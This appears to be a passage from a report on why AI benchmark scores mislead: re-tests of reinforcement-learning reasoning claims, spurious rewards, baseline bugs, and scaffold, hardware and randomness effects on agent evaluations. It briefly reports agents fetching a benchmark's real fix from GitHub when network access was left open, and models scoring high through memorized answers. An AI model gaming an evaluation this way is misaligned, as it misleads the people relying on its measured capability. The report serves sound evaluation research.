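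Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested the models with one program on one type of GPU. They ran AIME and AMC, another short contest, ten times each and the larger tests three times. They gave every model the temperature and prompt format that suited it, so the effort was equal even though the settings were not identical. These are the results for R1-Distill 1.5B and seven models that other developers had made from it by reinforcement learning:

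| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 | 84.1 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 84.2 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on AIME, AMC and a set of olympiad problems. In the re-test, their three models beat the starting model by 0.2 to 2.6 points on AIME 2024. On AMC they ranged from 2.3 points below it to 3.5 above, and on the olympiad problems they were within 1.3 points of it. None of these differences was statistically significant.

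DeepScaleR did much better, gaining 8.3 points on AIME 2024 and 8.0 on AIME 2025. FastCuRL gained 7.6 points on AIME 2024 but only 4.7 on AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting to familiar benchmarks. They also found no significant improvement in STILL-3. That seems too strict for AIME 2024, where STILL-3 gained 6 points, or about 2.6 standard errors by their own figures, but it gained only 1.7 points on AIME 2025.

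Reinforcement learning had a larger effect on models that had not already learned from R1. On MATH-500, Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% before reinforcement learning, 76.5% with the LIMR recipe and 79.4% with Oat-Zero. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. LIMR also raised the model's AIME 2024 score by 10 points but lowered its AIME 2025 score by about one.

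### Why supervised fine-tuning held up better

Models trained by imitation kept more of their gains on the newer exam. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model, scored 12.3% on AIME 2024 and 7.3% on AIME 2025. OpenThinker, the same model after supervised fine-tuning on R1's solutions, scored 30.5% and 26.0%, a gain of more than 18 points on each exam.

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning is the more mature method. But the comparison was not matched, because the two groups of models started from different weights and learned from different material. OpenThinker learned from a much larger model's solutions, while a small model in reinforcement learning learns only from its own attempts. R1-Distill had already learned from R1, so later training had less to add. Supervised fine-tuning can also overfit. OpenThinker's successor, OpenThinker2, scored far higher on AIME but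 lower on MATH-500 (81.6%, down from 88.3%), one of the tests missing from its developers' announcement.

The same re-test is evidence that large-scale reinforcement learning works. DeepSeek trained R1 that way, then used its solutions to train a 7-billion-weight model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 20.7% and 8.7% on the two AIME exams, and the new model scored 52.3% and 39.0%, though it could also write answers eight times as long. The re-tests in this section found smaller gains than first reported for particular recipes applied to small models. They give no reason to doubt the reasoning gains of frontier models, which in 2026 produced proofs for open problems in mathematics that chance variation in AIME scores cannot explain.

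### Random rewards and understated baselines

In June 2025 Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even when the rewards had nothing to do with correctness. They trained it in five ways that differed only in what earned a reward. It started at 49.4% on MATH-500 and gained:

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
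| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

The coin toss serves as a control, and rewarding correct answers added only 7.7 points more than it did. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models' training data, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other four rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, mostly gained little from the uninformative rewards or got worse. Shao and colleagues also tried two recently published methods, one that learns from majority votes and one that learns from a single example. Both worked on Qwen models but often failed on the others.

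Part of the explanation is that 49.4% was too low an estimate of what the untrained model could do. In *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including this one, and compared each paper's starting score with the model developer's own figure or with Hochlehnert and colleagues' re-test. Most of the papers had substantially understated the baseline, and in several the trained model scored lower than the untrained one did when tested properly. Likely causes include the wrong prompt format, a poor temperature setting, too short a limit on answer length, or a program that failed to find the answer in the text. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. Against that baseline, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the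 gain from correct rewards from 29.1 to 14.2.

A reader of the post on the forum LessWrong objected that this subtraction uses scores from two different test setups. Better testing might also raise the trained model's score by 15 points, leaving the original gain intact. Chandak and colleagues agreed that all the models should ideally go through the same test, but said that to their knowledge the papers had not released the trained weights. Two other papers had also measured about 64% for the untrained model, so the original baseline was probably too low, but without the trained model's score in the better setup, nobody could tell how much of the gain would remain. Chandak and colleagues defended a narrower claim, that a gain available from better test settings is not evidence of improved reasoning.

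Shao and colleagues' own experiments support that point. Making the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. Their follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reported that putting meaningless Latin-style placeholder text before each question raised the score by 19.4 points, almost as much as training with random rewards. The team maintained that its findings held under several prompts, so the baseline's sensitivity to prompts did not explain the whole effect.

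### What random rewards do to a model

If a coin toss decides the reward, GRPO is as likely to strengthen an answer as to weaken it, so training should not change the model on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the change that still occurs to clipping, which PPO made popular. Suppose the clipping limit is 20%. Once a word's probability has moved more than 20% from its value before the update, clipping blocks any push that would move it further and allows those that bring it back. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work through two cases in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. A word with a probability of 50% has limits at 40% and 60%, so corrections can go in either direction. For a word at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which is impossible, so any correction is upward and reinforces what the model already tended to do.

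Before training, about 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model had no way to run it. Of those answers, 61% were correct, compared with 28% of the rest. After training with uninformative rewards, over 90% of answers contained code. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably raised scores, which rose or fell by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a much simpler problem with two equally good choices, where GRPO drifted toward whichever choice the model initially preferred, but REINFORCE, an older algorithm, did not.

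Wu and colleagues think the training mainly brought out what the model had memorized. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, and Llama 3.1 did so in 3.8%. On a newer benchmark, neither model could complete a single problem. The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and trained Qwen on them. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

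The first experiment is strong evidence of contamination. The second is weaker evidence that contamination caused the gains, because the new problems were also different in kind. They were long calculations with awkward decimals, and the researchers gave partial credit for near misses. A habit that helps with competition problems, such as writing the solution as a program, may not help with these calculations.

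Later results make it unlikely that memory explains every case. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2025) argues that uninformative rewards can help even without contamination. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an early version of OLMo 2 with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens instead of questions. When the prompt still told the model to solve a mathematics problem, its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, weighs clipping, contamination and the model's general strength as explanations, but considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

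Under each of these explanations, the random rewards brought out something the model already had. Shao and colleagues' first abstract described the rewards as eliciting "strong mathematical reasoning", and the February 2026 version adds that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The *Spurious Rewards* paper presented at a 2026 conference recommends testing new methods on several model families and including a run with uninformative rewards as a control.

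### A baseline weakened by software bugs

Sometimes the error was in how the baseline was trained rather than how it was tested. Several 2025 papers proposed combining imitation and reinforcement learning in a single stage, and reported better results than the standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of that advantage to two bugs in widely used training software.

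To save memory, the software splits each batch of examples into portions and adds up their corrections before it updates the weights. Because of the first bug, only the first portion's corrections reached the update. The second bug gave some words in the examples too much weight and others too little. Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by supervised fine-tuning with each combination of repairs, three times each, and averaged its scores on six benchmarks:

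| | Second bug present | Second bug fixed |
|---|---|---|
| First bug present | 48.3 | 49.1 |
| First bug fixed | 53.4 | 54.0 |

Fixing both bugs added 5.7 points to the baseline, nearly all from the first fix. The new methods ran on different software that did not have the first bug, so that bug lowered only the baseline's score. SRFT, one of the new methods, was instead compared with a baseline that had poor training settings. Better settings raised that baseline by 5.5 points and cut SRFT's lead from 7.6 points to 2.1. The same kind of unequal tuning had made new designs look better than the LSTM.

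With the repairs, the standard sequence averaged 57.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, and the best of the five new methods, SRFT, averaged 53.2%. SRFT scored higher on science and general-knowledge questions, 62.5% to 59.9%. On a Llama model, the standard sequence reached 43.7% and the next-best method 21.5%, though that gap may be overstated because the earlier papers had used a simpler prompt for Llama. Limozin and colleagues took most of the scores for competing methods from published results and re-ran only two of the new methods, once each. In their run, LUFFY scored 46.3%, compared with the 50.1% its developers had reported.

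Reinforcement learning still helped once the baseline was sound. It raised the average score from 52.2% to 57.0% on Qwen and from 33.9% to 43.7% on Llama when added after supervised fine-tuning. On Qwen, the gain was 6.8 points on AIME 2024 and 1.6 points on AIME 2025.

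## How much scaffolds, hardware and chance move agent scores, 2024 to 2026

An agent may issue a hundred commands before it finishes a task, and the scaffold carries out each one. Some researchers have measured score gaps of 10 to 30 points between scaffolds running the same model, while others have found almost no difference.

### One agent run, step by step

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a test in which an agent must fix a real bug in an open-source project. Epoch AI first puts the project, as it stood when the bug was reported, in a container (an isolated computing environment). It deletes the project's later history, including the human fix, and blocks network access. Liu and Han (2026) left the network open in some early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?* and had to discard them because the agent fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of trials with DeepSeek and Qwen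 models.

The scaffold then sends the model the bug report, a description of its tools, its token budget and an instruction not to change the tests. The model replies with reasoning and a request, perhaps to search the code for a function name. The scaffold runs the command in the container, adds the output to the conversation, notes how many tokens are left and sends everything back to the model. This loop, known as ReAct, repeats until the model submits its work or exceeds a limit. Finally, the scorer runs the hidden tests on the changed code.

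The scaffold resends the whole conversation at every step, so token use grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads about 5 million tokens. Most of that is text it has just processed, which hosting companies cache and charge less for. Epoch AI sets separate limits of 2 million uncached and 20 million cached tokens, and says that models rarely reach them unless they get stuck in a loop.

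A long conversation can also outgrow the model's context window. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of handling this with four models. The simplest stopped the run with an error, while others replaced old command outputs with short placeholders or had the model summarize the earlier conversation. Shortening the conversation helped most when the window was small, mainly because the agent could then run long enough to edit the code and check it.

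The programming interface between scaffold and model can also affect scores. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reported that its newer interface adds up to 3 points on SWE-bench Verified. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, another agent benchmark.

### Large differences between scaffolds

*SWE-agent* (2024) was an early demonstration of how much a scaffold can move scores. It gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a file viewer, a search tool and an editor that checks for errors, and the model scored 10.7 points higher than it did with only ordinary shell commands. Six repeat runs of the finished system on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, so chance is unlikely to explain a gain of that size.

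*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) collects similar cases from the following year. GPT-4o scored 23% with the SWE-agent scaffold and 33.2% with the Agentless scaffold. Claude 3.7 rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless. Brand and Denain noticed that some models often failed to call Epoch AI's tools correctly, which ended the run. They add that some scaffolds generate several solutions and choose the best, so part of a scaffold's gain may come from extra computation.

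Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds still moved newer models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. In February 2026 Epoch AI overhauled its own scaffold, computing environments and token limits for the benchmark and re-ran its key models, which scored significantly higher. Since all three parts of the setup changed together, the improvement can't be credited to the scaffold alone. Epoch AI gave the new version its own number and removed older results from its default chart, which keeps readers from comparing different models' scores from before and after the overhaul and calling the difference progress.

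*Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) looked for scaffold effects across 18 models and eight benchmarks, using results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). HAL typically runs a model both in HAL's general-purpose scaffold, which acts by writing Python code, and in a specialist scaffold made for the benchmark. In the most extreme cases, the specialist scaffold achieved the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. The researchers estimate that algorithmic progress would take about two years to cut prices that much.

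They also concluded that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than models did. They started with a regression that predicts each result from the benchmark and the cost:

ln(A / (1 − A)) = b + β · log(cost)

A is accuracy, b is a constant for each benchmark, and β is the effect of spending more. The transformation on the left gives more weight to gains near 100%, so a rise from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as one from 50% to 51%. The equation had an adjusted R² of 0.519, so it explained about 52% of the variation after a penalty for the number of terms. In two separate refits, adding a term for each scaffold improved the fit more than adding a term for each model.

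Two features of this design probably favor scaffolds. Stronger models tend to cost more, so the cost term may absorb some of the model's effect. Most scaffolds in the data appear on only one benchmark, so a scaffold's term can fit that benchmark exactly, while each model has a single term for coding, web browsing and science. In Bulut's analysis of SWE-bench Verified, which did not control for cost in this way, the model accounted for most of the variation.

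The result also depends on HAL's general-purpose scaffold, the baseline for nearly every comparison. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the specialists would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. A stronger baseline would presumably have reduced their advantage. On GAIA, a benchmark of research and office tasks, changing the scaffold helped some models and hurt others, and two models kept the same order only about 58% of the time.

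Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more controlled comparison, with five models, three scaffolds and hypotheses registered in advance. The largest gap between scaffolds was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. It scored 56% in a plain ReAct loop and 84% in a scaffold where it acted as planner, actor and rater. GPT-5.5's scores on the same questions varied by only 6 points.

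A software fault at Anthropic's end caused many runs to fail in the two more elaborate scaffolds, and Starace excluded those runs from the 28-point figure. Counting them as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. The ReAct version also lacked a text editor and had a web browser instead of a search tool. In Starace's statistical model, Opus benefits nearly equally from the planner-actor-rater scaffold and from a simpler one that makes a plan and then follows it. Those two scaffolds shared a set of tools, so the tools may have mattered more than the division into roles. Starace also turned off the models' built-in reasoning, which might otherwise have done some of the planning.

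### Small differences between scaffolds

METR, a nonprofit, measures the time horizons of AI agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that METR predicts the agent will complete half the time. Some readers suspected that METR's simple scaffolds held the models back. In February 2026, METR compared these scaffolds with two commercial products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

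METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in its own version of ReAct. It tested GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a scaffold in which copies of the model give advice, propose actions and rate them before one is carried out. To account for chance, METR used the bootstrap, repeating each comparison on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it may have done worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

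These percentages show only which scaffold came out ahead, not by how much, so either could still have a modest advantage. METR also compared each product with the scaffold that seemed to work better for its model in preliminary results, which was ReAct for Opus and Triframe for GPT-5. To check whether Claude Code had run short of tokens, METR raised the budget from 8 million to 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed. Companies design both products for people who check in on the work, which may put them at a disadvantage in an unattended test. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, although no user was present.

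Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. The scaffolds had almost the same instructions, and each run had the same 15-minute limit:

| | Solved, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Solved, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
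| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |

For the same model, accuracy differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, while OpenCode appeared to use about 40 times as many tokens as Goose for each solved task. (A second count in the paper has slightly fewer solved tasks and puts the largest accuracy gap at 10 points.)

The Goose token figures look too low. With Qwen, they average about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 for each of its 18 turns. That is less than the 800 tokens that Liu and Han measured for instructions and tool descriptions alone in a deliberately minimal scaffold. Vats and Golev took the Goose totals from one kind of record and the OpenCode and OpenHands totals from another. They list token accounting as a possible cause of the gap, though they consider the 40-fold ratio robust. The OpenCode and OpenHands totals, both from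 the same kind of record, differed by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8.

### Running the same agent again

With 50 tasks and one attempt at each, a difference of 8 points is four tasks, and an agent can easily gain or lose that many by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the effect of chance in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. Repeated scores from an unchanged setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination of model and scaffold. Two runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their text, and an early difference in wording or choice of file could lead to a different solution.

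The standard deviation of a score was above 1.5 points even at a temperature of 0. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of at least 2.1 points, so a published gain of 2 or 3 points could easily be noise if each score comes from one run. *LemonHarness Technical Report* (2026) reports a 5.6-point spread across three runs of GPT-5.5 within four days. With the LemonHarness scaffold, the model scored 94.4%, 92.1% and 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

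Liu and Han used such repeat runs as a yardstick for scaffolds. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that offers only a command line. These are some of their results on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where each number is the tasks solved in one run:

| | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
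| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |

No scaffold did best with every model. At the median, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of these tasks, the same share as repeating a run with nothing changed. Changing the model altered 26%. Liu and Han also ran four of the models on most of the remaining 455 tasks, enough to detect smaller differences. Averaged over those models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

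A single run can mislead. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a statistically significant difference that Liu and Han could have published as a scaffold effect. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

A few effects were too large to dismiss as noise. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on the larger set. This may be partly due to the limit on the length of a single reply. When the model reached the limit, Claude Code asked it to continue, but OpenCode did not, and OpenCode lost 33 attempts that ended this way. When Liu and Han raised the limit on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, just short of statistical significance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash,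 OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks, although the two were less than 2 points apart on the rest.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from treating accuracy and cost together. The 100-fold and 40-fold differences are in cost or token use, and a scaffold can waste tokens without solving fewer tasks. Liu and Han found that the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. With that model, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, and Claude Code was not detectably more accurate. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode. The lightest scaffold is not always the cheapest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude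 Code, and the longer history cancelled out the savings from the lighter scaffold.

Cost doesn't explain gaps of 11, 15 or 28 points in accuracy. A second explanation is that scaffolds mainly help weak models by supplying what they lack, and Fan and colleagues found some support for this when they switched parts of their scaffold on and off. A written plan made weaker models more accurate because it kept them working until they attempted a fix. With stronger models, it mostly saved money by cutting out unnecessary checking. Special tools for reading and editing files helped models that were poor at using the command line, while the others could do without them.

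But a stronger model isn't always less sensitive to its scaffold. Starace had predicted that sensitivity would fall as models got stronger, and on the easier GAIA questions the gaps did shrink from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus, Anthropic's small, medium and large models, once the faulty runs were left out. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. A strong model can also look insensitive because it has little room to improve. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 93% and 95% in all three scaffolds on Liu and Han's larger task set.

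The type of scaffold explains more. METR, Vats and Golev, and Liu and Han all compared general-purpose scaffolds that worked properly, while many of the largest gaps involved a scaffold made for one benchmark, a missing tool or a model that couldn't use the tools it had. Some large gaps mostly reflect whether the scaffold was connected to the benchmark correctly. Liu and Han cite another study in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

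A specialist scaffold can also do the work that the benchmark was supposed to test. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), strong models built scaffolds to help the weaker GPT-5.4-mini answer questions about what characters in a story know or believe. The strong models could study 5% of the questions. The best scaffold raised average accuracy from 49% to 91%, mainly by replacing the weaker model's reasoning with ordinary code. The result shows how much a scaffold can add when its builder knows the form of the questions, although these were not agent tasks.

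Two well-made general scaffolds running a current model will therefore probably differ by a few points, with occasional exceptions as large as OpenCode's 14-point lead. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% in mini-SWE-agent, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores were so close to the ceiling. A minimal scaffold was clearly enough by then, perhaps partly because models had memorized the fixes, since 97% is well above the roughly 84% that OpenAI's audit suggested a programmer could reach without guessing hidden requirements. The small scaffold effects on this benchmark may not hold for unfamiliar software.

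### Memory and time limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that hardware limits can change an agent's score. The company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Its computers shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory, while the leaderboard's hosting company allowed brief excesses. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six hardware configurations, from strict limits to none. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones.

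Allowing three times the recommended resources cut the share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score barely changed because most of those attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond three times, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, because the extra memory let the agent use methods that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large collection of Python software, which used up a small container's memory before they had written any of the solution. A model that wrote the calculation from scratch could succeed in the same container.

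Strict resource limits favor economical methods, while generous ones favor heavy resource use. Either is reasonable to test, but moving to larger machines between two releases will raise the score even if the model hasn't changed. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their hardware.

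Time limits can have a larger effect than memory. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared Codex with a plain scaffold called Terminus-2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Codex was ahead by about 20 points with GPT-5.4 and 30 with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. When they allowed up to 32 times as long for each task, the gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini. Terminus-2 had scored lower mostly because it was slower and ran out of time. At the normal limit, more than half of all failed attempts had timed out.

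Someone waiting for a bug fix would still prefer the faster scaffold, but the 20 points don't measure how difficult a problem each system could solve. The result also suggests another reason for the disagreement about scaffolds, since a tight time limit can turn a difference in speed into a difference in accuracy.

### Repairing the tasks

Terminal-Bench 2.1 itself is a corrected edition of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The original had passed human review, automated checks and attempts to cheat the scorer before its release, but Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks. In 57% of the faulty tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed. One task asked the agent to speed up a database query, for example, and its tests required every byte of the database file to stay the same, which the instructions had never mentioned. In 43%, something the task depended on, such as a software package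 or a website, had changed since the release. Others allowed too little memory or time. (A task could have more than one fault.)

They then ran 19 combinations of model and scaffold on both editions. Scores rose by as much as 12 points, though the models were unchanged. The order hardly changed. The rank correlation was 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order), and no system moved more than three places. It is therefore fairly safe to rank systems within either edition, but not to compare a new model's score on 2.1 with an old model's score on 2.0.

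The repairs didn't help every system equally, so subtracting a fixed number of points would not make the two editions comparable. On average, a system that scored 60% on the old edition would score about 64.5% on the new one. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored over 7 points above this trend and rose three places, while the two weakest systems lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, and a repair makes little difference to an agent that couldn't have solved the task anyway. Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change. Agents solved them at most 15% of the time before the repairs and more than half the time afterwards, largely because the old tests had rejected valid solutions.

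### Models trained inside their own scaffolds

It is harder to divide credit between a model and its scaffold when a company trains the model inside the scaffold it will later sell. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks through a scaffold, and the training strengthens habits that suit that scaffold's tools and prompts. Gundlach and colleagues note that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and also adjust Claude Code to suit Claude. They could not establish whether this explains why Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, one of their benchmarks.

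Liu and Han cite clearer evidence from another study, in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when researchers moved them to another. The untrained models' scores varied far less between scaffolds. Suppose a model scores 40 in both scaffold A and scaffold B, and after training in A it scores 70 in A and 41 in B. Researchers who replaced A with B in an ablation would see the trained model lose 29 points and would credit those points to A, although the original model scored no higher in A than in B. Researchers who kept A and compared the two models would credit training with 30 points, although only one of them carries over to B. The other 29 points come from the interaction between the training and the scaffold, even though only the weights changed.

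No choice of scaffold gives a neutral comparison when models' training resembles some scaffolds more than others. The Center for AI Safety tests every model in Terminus-2, instead of in each developer's own product, to keep the comparison fair (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). This removes differences between scaffolds, but it may favor models whose training resembled Terminus-2. Testing each model in its developer's scaffold avoids that problem but brings back the differences in tools, speed and prompts.

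Tests of current commercial models suggest that they often gain little from running in their own developer's scaffold. METR found no significant benefit from Claude Code for Opus 4.5 or from Codex for GPT-5. In Liu and Han's tests on the 45 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code and 37 or 38 in other scaffolds, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 in DeepSeek's scaffold and 19 to 23 in others. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that might have been much better suited to Codex, but it doubted that switching to that version would more than double the time horizon.

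We can't tell from these results how much the training helped, because a company may have trained its model in several scaffolds, or in one with tools like everyone else's. To find out, researchers would have to train copies of the same starting model in different scaffolds and test each copy in all of them, much as Wightman and colleagues swapped training recipes between two image-recognition networks. Only the developers can do that for the leading commercial models. Outsiders can measure how much a finished model's score drops in another scaffold, but not how well it would have scored there with different training.

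## Changes of measuring method in METR's time-horizon trend, 2025 to 2026

METR's chart of time horizons begins with GPT-2, a model from 2019, and the test setup could not stay the same throughout. New models have become too capable for the tasks, companies have withdrawn old models, and METR has replaced the software that runs the tests. Each of these changes can move a point on the chart even when the model's weights haven't changed.

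Many people use the chart to judge autonomy risks, the dangers of AI systems that can carry out long projects without human help. An agent that fails at tasks longer than ten minutes is unlikely to run a cyberattack or a research program alone, but one that can finish a month's work might. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the forecasters at the AI Futures Project consider it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs.

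Such forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time, the number of days the longest time horizon takes to double. In January 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 5.3 hours. Five more doublings would bring it to about 170 hours, or a month of full-time work. That would take 27 months with a doubling time of 165 days, but less than 22 months with one of 131 days. METR has published both figures for the period since 2023, 165 days before it changed its method and 131 days after.

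### From test results to a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Skilled people first attempt each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where nobody has succeeded or tried, a researcher estimates the time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the testers then choose a suitable scaffold for each model on a small set of practice tasks before they run it several times on the real ones. The chart therefore compares models in the best setup METR has found for each, not in one fixed setup. (METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex suggested that its own scaffolds were not holding the models back.)

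METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes. The 50% time horizon is h, because when t equals h the exponent is zero and p is one half. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

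For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 0.25. A model with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.7 therefore has an 80% horizon of

120 × 0.25^(1/0.7) = 120 × 0.138 = 17 minutes.

On the same curve, its chance of success on a four-hour task is 38%. A model with a two-hour horizon can therefore fail often on much shorter tasks and sometimes succeed on much longer ones. It also doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

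### What changed in January 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes two changes made at once. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228 and left only 102 tasks unchanged. It also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, a widely used program from the UK AI Security Institute.

METR changed its method mainly to measure strong models better. It increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, although it had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. METR re-measured 14 of the 33 models on the old chart. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some had been too weak when they came out to affect the trend.

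The new doubling times, in days, depend on which years the trend covers:

| Models released | Old method | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The first row could hardly have changed much, because METR reused the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR described progress since 2023 as 20% faster under the new method. Strictly, the doubling time fell by 21%, which means 26% more doublings per year.

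### The same two models, 40 days apart

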